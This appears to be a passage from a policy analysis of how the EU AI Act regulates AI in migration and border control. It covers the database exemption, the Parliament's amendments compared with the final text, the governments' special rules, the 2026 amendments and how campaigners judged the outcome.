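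The EDPB and EDPS had made the most detailed objections a year before. They thought operators had enough time, since the Act would apply only two years after it entered into force, and they opposed giving any existing system longer. They wanted systems already in operation to meet all the requirements after "a certain implementation phase". They also found the term "significant changes" unclear, and suggested that Article 83 use a lower threshold found elsewhere in the Commission's proposal, which required a new assessment after any change that might affect a system's compliance.

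They also complained that a system can become more dangerous even if nobody changes it, for example when attackers find a new way to fool it. They wanted Article 83 to take account of such outside threats, which matter for databases that hold the fingerprints and faces of millions of people. The EU adopted their main proposal, a phase-in followed by full compliance, but over a far longer period than they had wanted.

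### From an exemption to a deadline

The Council settled its position first. Member states' ambassadors unanimously approved a compromise text on 18 November 2022 and sent it to ministers for their meeting on 6 December (Council of the European Union, 2022). The Council seems to have left the exemption in place. The Commission's cut-off date was later kept in the negotiations even though the Parliament had voted to change it, which suggests that the governments defended the date.

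On 14 June 2023 the Parliament voted to replace the exemption with a deadline. Operators of AI systems already in service when the Act entered into force would have had four years from that date to comply. Newer systems would have had to comply as soon as the relevant rules applied. The Parliament also wanted the EU to take the Act's requirements into account in the regular evaluations of the databases and whenever it replaced or amended the laws behind them.

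In December 2023, the negotiators reached a deal that combined the two approaches. Algolia's *Article 83*, an unofficial copy of the agreed text, has the Commission's cut-off of 12 months after the Act begins to apply, but systems in service by then lost their permanent exemption and had to comply by the end of 2030. The final Act set exact dates. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, operators have until 31 December 2030 to make an AI component of the databases comply if it was in service before 2 August 2027.

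The dates for each version below assume the Act's actual entry into force on 1 August 2024.

| Version | Database AI with special treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal as Kilpatrick and Jones describe it | In use by August 2023 | Exempt unless its mandate changed significantly |
| The Commission's actual proposal, 2021 | In use before August 2027 | Exempt unless a new law changed it significantly |
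| The Parliament's position, 2023 | In use before August 2024 | Must comply by August 2028 |
| The final Act, 2024 | In use before 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |

The final Act adopted the Parliament's principle but not most of its timing. ETIAS was not in service in August 2024, so the Parliament's version would have given it no extra time to comply. The final Act gives it until the end of 2030, provided that it enters service before 2 August 2027.

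Two other changes in Article 111(1) affected the exemption, one narrowing it and the other widening it. The bans in Article 5 have applied to the databases since February 2025, regardless of the deadline. But the negotiators dropped the Commission's exception for significant changes, so an operator might redesign an old component in 2028 and still wait until the end of 2030 to comply, unless the redesign was so thorough that it created a new system.

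The EU explains the rule as an exception made "in light of public accountability", in a recital reproduced by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya. The reference to accountability makes sense because the rule, though it gives authorities more than six years, is stricter than the one for private operators. A company whose high-risk system was in use before the rules applied never has to comply unless it significantly changes the system. Public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 for most of their older high-risk systems and five months later for the databases.

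In their 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and the Council left Article 111(1), which sets the dates for the EU databases, unchanged. They rewrote Article 111(2), on other high-risk systems, and added a paragraph on AI-generated content. They also postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which changed how Article 111(1) works.

Under the 2024 timetable, the high-risk duties would have begun a year before the cut-off for the databases, so a component that entered service during that year would have had extra time to comply that other new systems lacked. Now the cut-off comes four months before the duties begin. A database component that enters service in those four months is too late for Article 111(1), but it probably counts as an existing system under Article 111(2), with a deadline of 2 August 2030. It would then have to comply five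 months before the older components. A component that enters service after 2 December 2027 must meet the high-risk duties from the start.

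## Which recommendations did the Parliament adopt, and which became law?

The European Parliament accepted seven of the eight main recommendations at least in part, and five of those reached the 2024 Act in some form. The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and then negotiated with the Council. The table compares the Commission's proposal with the Parliament's amendments (European Parliament, 2024) and the final law (AGORA, *EU AI Act*, 2024). Numbers such as 7(b) refer to points of Annex III, and "am." refers to the Parliament's amendments.

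| Recommendation | 2021 proposal | Parliament, June 2023 | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recital on international obligations | No mention of the Refugee Convention (recital 39) | Added (am. 70) | Kept (recital 60) |
| Ban on individual risk assessment | High-risk, 7(b) | High-risk (am. 733) | High-risk, 7(b) |
| Ban on AI lie detectors and emotion recognition | Both high-risk, 7(a) | Ban on emotion recognition at borders (am. 226); lie detectors high-risk (am. 732) | Both high-risk, 7(a) and 1(c) |
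| High-risk status for forecasting, and a ban where it serves to stop movement | Not listed | High-risk (am. 737); no ban | Not listed |
| High-risk status for biometric identification | Remote identification only, 1(a) | All identification (am. 711); ban on live remote identification in public places (am. 220) | Remote identification, 1(a), and identification in migration control, 7(d) |
| High-risk status for border surveillance | Not listed | High-risk if meant to detect, recognise or identify people (am. 736) | The same, except for verifying travel documents, 7(d) |
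| High-risk status for tools that assess evidence | Only as part of examining applications, 7(d) | Explicit (am. 735) | Explicit, 7(c) |
| End of the database exemption | Exemption, Article 83(1) | Four-year deadline (am. 686) | Deadline at the end of 2030, Article 111(1) |

The table makes the outcome look a little better than it was, because the final Act is weaker than the Commission's proposal in several places.

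### What the Parliament accepted and refused

Only the recital on international obligations, recital 60, entered the final Act almost unchanged. Under it, neither member states nor EU bodies should use AI to get around the Refugee Convention, infringe non-refoulement or deny people safe and legal ways into the EU. Recitals "do not bind on their own", according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. A refugee could therefore cite recital 60 to support a claim, but not as its legal basis.

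The change on evidence has more practical effect. The Parliament added tools that help authorities judge the "veracity of evidence" in asylum, visa and residence cases, and the final Act refers to the "reliability of evidence". This removes most of the doubt about whether the software used in the German phone searches is high-risk. Software that compares a phone's contents with an applicant's story assesses evidence, so it is now high-risk if an authority uses it to examine the application. The Parliament also extended point 7 to contractors working for public authorities and to EU agencies such as Frontex, and the final Act kept both.

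On surveillance, Kilpatrick and Jones wanted high-risk status for every AI system used in border control, but the Parliament included only systems meant to detect, recognise or identify people. That would probably cover FOLDOUT, an EU research project on detecting border crossers through foliage. It is less clear whether it would cover software that tracks boats, even though the people at risk of a pushback are aboard them. A provider could argue that its system detects vessels and that the coast guard finds the people.

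The same entry does extend the rules on biometrics. Point 1 covers only remote identification, but point 7(d) has no such limit, so it may cover the matching service shared by the EU databases, which compares fingerprints that travellers give in person. It probably doesn't cover ordinary passport gates, which only verify identity.

The Parliament refused to ban individual risk assessment of migrants. It did vote to prohibit software that profiles people to predict a "criminal or administrative offence" (am. 224). Overstaying a visa is an administrative offence in many countries, so this ban, read literally, might have covered the scoring of irregular-migration risk in ETIAS. But the Parliament kept migration risk assessment on the high-risk list, which would have made little sense if it had meant to ban it, and its recital on the ban is only about law enforcement. The final ban covers only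 predictions of crime, and only those based solely on profiling or on personality traits.

The Parliament also loosened the high-risk list as a whole. Under the proposal, every system in Annex III was automatically high-risk. The Parliament added the condition that a system must pose a "significant risk of harm" (am. 234). Providers who thought their system posed no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which could object within three months. Under the final Act, providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt, but it must do only something minor, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory task. They must document their reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile people can't be exempt, so the high-risk duties still apply to traveller scoring, but they might not apply to a tool that sorts or translates asylum files.

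### What the Parliament lost

The largest loss from the Parliament's text was the ban on emotion recognition in border management. The Parliament had explained in a recital that expressions of emotion vary between cultures and even within one person, and that the technology was unreliable, which was close to Kilpatrick and Jones's reasoning. The final ban covers only workplaces and schools, except for uses with medical or safety reasons. An EU border force may therefore use emotion recognition software on travellers, though not on its own guards at work, if the software meets the high-risk requirements and other laws permit it.

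Even the Parliament's version might not have banned iBorderCtrl's lie detector. The Parliament left "polygraphs and similar tools" on the high-risk list where other laws allowed them, so a court would have had to decide whether software that looks for lies is inferring an emotion. The recital supports a broad reading of the ban, because it also mentions facial expressions, pulse and voice. Kilpatrick and Jones had asked for a ban on both emotion recognition and lie detectors, but the Parliament clearly banned only emotion recognition.

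The final Act neither bans migration forecasting nor classes it as high-risk. The Parliament had classed systems that predict "trends related to migration movement and border crossing" as high-risk, but had refused to ban forecasts that serve to stop people moving. Kilpatrick and Jones describe Frontex showing visiting members of the Parliament how it monitored social media to learn of groups organising to travel towards the EU. A system that forecasts such movements without assessing any individual would be exempt from the high-risk requirements today, just as under the 2021 proposal. The Commission can still add forecasting to Annex III by delegated act. Trilogues are held behind closed doors, so it is hard to tell what the Parliament received in exchange for giving up the high-risk classification.

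The Parliament also failed to keep its full ban on live remote biometric identification in public places, which would have applied to border authorities as well as the police. The final ban again covers only law enforcement and has exceptions. According to Biometric Update's *AI Act leaves asylum seekers unprotected*, the governments had excluded border control areas from the definition of "publicly accessible spaces", and a recital in the final Act contains the same exclusion. Even the police could therefore use live facial recognition at a border checkpoint without breaking this ban, although the system would be classed as high-risk.

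Migrants ended up with less protection on travel documents than the Commission had proposed. The Commission's proposal listed software that checks whether passports and supporting papers are genuine, and the Parliament kept that entry (am. 734). The Council deleted it in its November 2022 text, along with the entries for deepfake detection and crime analytics by the police. The negotiators followed the Council and wrote an exception for "the verification of travel documents" into point 7(d).

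The exception has some merit, because checking a hologram or a chip is routine and concerns the document more than the person. But if software wrongly marks a genuine passport as forged, the holder may miss a flight or lose credibility in an asylum claim. The exception's scope is also uncertain, because it appears in point 7(d) but not in point 7(c), which covers evidence. The same program might be exempt from high-risk duties at an airport gate but subject to them in an asylum office that uses it to assess a claim.

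### The governments' case and the special rules

The Council gave its reasons in the note accompanying its November 2022 text to ministers. It wanted law-enforcement authorities to have enough flexibility in using high-risk AI, subject to safeguards, and it wanted to protect sensitive operational data. The note is mostly about policing, but several articles of the Council's text treat border, immigration and asylum authorities the same way. Two of these special rules are in the final Act.

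The Council wanted to exempt migration authorities entirely from registering their systems in the public EU database. Under the compromise in Article 49(4), providers and authorities register these systems in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national supervisors can open. The entries are also shorter and leave out, for example, the description of the data a system uses and how it works.

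There is a good argument for withholding technical details, because knowing what a document scanner looks for would help a forger. The argument is weaker for hiding that a system exists, who supplies it and which country uses it. Kilpatrick and Jones had urged campaigners to find out who was building border technology. The public register would have given campaigners much of that information for systems in use, but they will now have to rely on procurement records, leaks and freedom-of-information requests.

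The restriction also affects Article 27, one of the Act's better additions, which requires public authorities to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The coalition had asked for this duty, and the proposal lacked it. Most public authorities must put a summary of the findings in the database, but migration authorities don't have to, even in the closed section.

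The other special rule relaxes human oversight. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Commission had proposed this for all users. The final Act waives it in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. At a busy crossing, checking every match a second time would take up a lot of staff time. But a wrong match can lead to detention or refusal of entry, and a second check is a fairly simple protection against that. The waiver is narrow, since the rule never applied to risk scores or lie detectors, and a border guard can't skip the second check unless a law allows it.

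Despite these exceptions, member states must appoint either their data protection authority or another body with similar guarantees of independence to supervise AI in border management. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees Frontex and other EU bodies.

### The guidelines and the 2026 amendments

In its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission treats the emotion recognition ban as limited to workplaces and schools, in line with the Act's wording. Guidelines on the high-risk list matter more for borders, because the open questions about boats, passports and "preparatory" tasks all concern which systems count as high-risk. The Act required the Commission to publish the high-risk guidelines, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026.

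Lawmakers said they postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 partly because this kind of guidance and technical standards had been delayed. In the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, they argued that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs too much, partly because member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. For border systems, this means another 16 months in which the bans apply but the high-risk duties do not.

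The amendments also provide that once one unit of a system is lawfully in service before the start date, later units of the same type and model count as existing systems, as long as the design stays the same. For example, a border force that installs a scoring tool at one airport in November 2027 could install the same tool at 20 more crossings during 2028 and 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. It would have until 2 August 2030 to make every installation comply.

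Other changes affect border authorities indirectly. Authorities that use high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This would make it easier to test whether a visa algorithm disadvantages a particular group, but the amendments do not require such tests. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation on a system through the authority that supervises it, which partly makes up for the closed register.

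Lawmakers did not change point 7 of Annex III or the waiver of double verification. They added bans to Article 5 on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but none of the additions concerns migration.

### How campaigners judged the result

The European Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition condemned it the same day in a joint statement, *A dangerous precedent* (2024). Signatories included Statewatch, Access Now, PICUM, Amnesty International and Niovi Vavoula, whose earlier criticism of the proposal supports several of Kilpatrick and Jones's points.

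In the version published by EDRi, the signatories object to a "parallel legal framework" for police, migration and national security authorities, and blame pressure from governments, police and the security industry. They also complain that companies may still export systems banned in the EU. They describe the special rules fairly, but overstate the case when they claim that these authorities escape "the most important rules and safeguards". Outside national security, which the Act excludes completely, the exemptions mainly concern public disclosure, and a high-risk border system must still meet the requirements on risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight.

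In 2025, Statewatch published *Automating Authority*, a report on "security AI", its term for AI used in policing, borders, immigration, asylum and criminal justice. The chapter on the Act's exemptions, *Cop out*, warns of possible future uses such as assigning asylum seekers to detention centres and monitoring how well individual migrants integrate. Statewatch knew of no authority yet using AI for these purposes. Neither use clearly fits point 7 unless the software also rates people as risks, so the list may have gaps beyond those that Kilpatrick and Jones found in 2022.

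In Statewatch's *EU's secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report*, Romain Lanneau, a co-author of the 2025 report, said that police agencies and companies had "convinced European legislators to include wide exceptions" and that police forces would judge the legality of their own experiments. The Council's text shows that governments wanted several of the exceptions, but it doesn't show what part companies played. The second claim is partly right, since providers of most migration systems check their own compliance before use, but independent supervisors can investigate afterwards.

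### Did the report influence the law?

The timing suggests that campaigners had some effect. In April 2022 Benifei and Tudorache's draft contained no bans or high-risk uses specific to migration. By June 2023 the Parliament had adopted a ban on emotion recognition at borders, new high-risk entries for surveillance and forecasting, and the recital on refugee law. In between, the coalition gave members of the Parliament draft amendments that they could table with few changes. "A clear and present danger" contains explanations and examples, so any wording that members borrowed probably came from the coalition's paper.

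Others were asking for the same things. In 2021, almost a year before the Statewatch report, the EU's data protection authorities had called for a ban on nearly all emotion recognition and objected to the database exemption. The Parliament cited their opinion at the start of its text (am. 2), although EU laws routinely list the opinions of official bodies there. In December 2022, a wider group of organisations repeated the coalition's main demands in a joint statement. Two months before the Parliament voted, a Euronews article (2023) warned that "seemingly innocuous forecasts" could help authorities push people back, and cited the Border Violence Monitoring Network on the use of AI in pushbacks.

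The coalition as a whole probably helped to put migration into the Parliament's position, but there is no good evidence that Kilpatrick and Jones's Statewatch report made a separate difference. The best evidence of direct influence would be an individual member's amendment that copied the coalition's wording. Members' amendments are public, and Parltrack's *Activities of Brando BENIFEI related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 254 from Benifei alone. The text that the Parliament finally adopted is weaker evidence because it does not record who suggested each change. It also lacks the report's most distinctive demand, a ban on forecasting used to "interdict, curtail or prevent movement".
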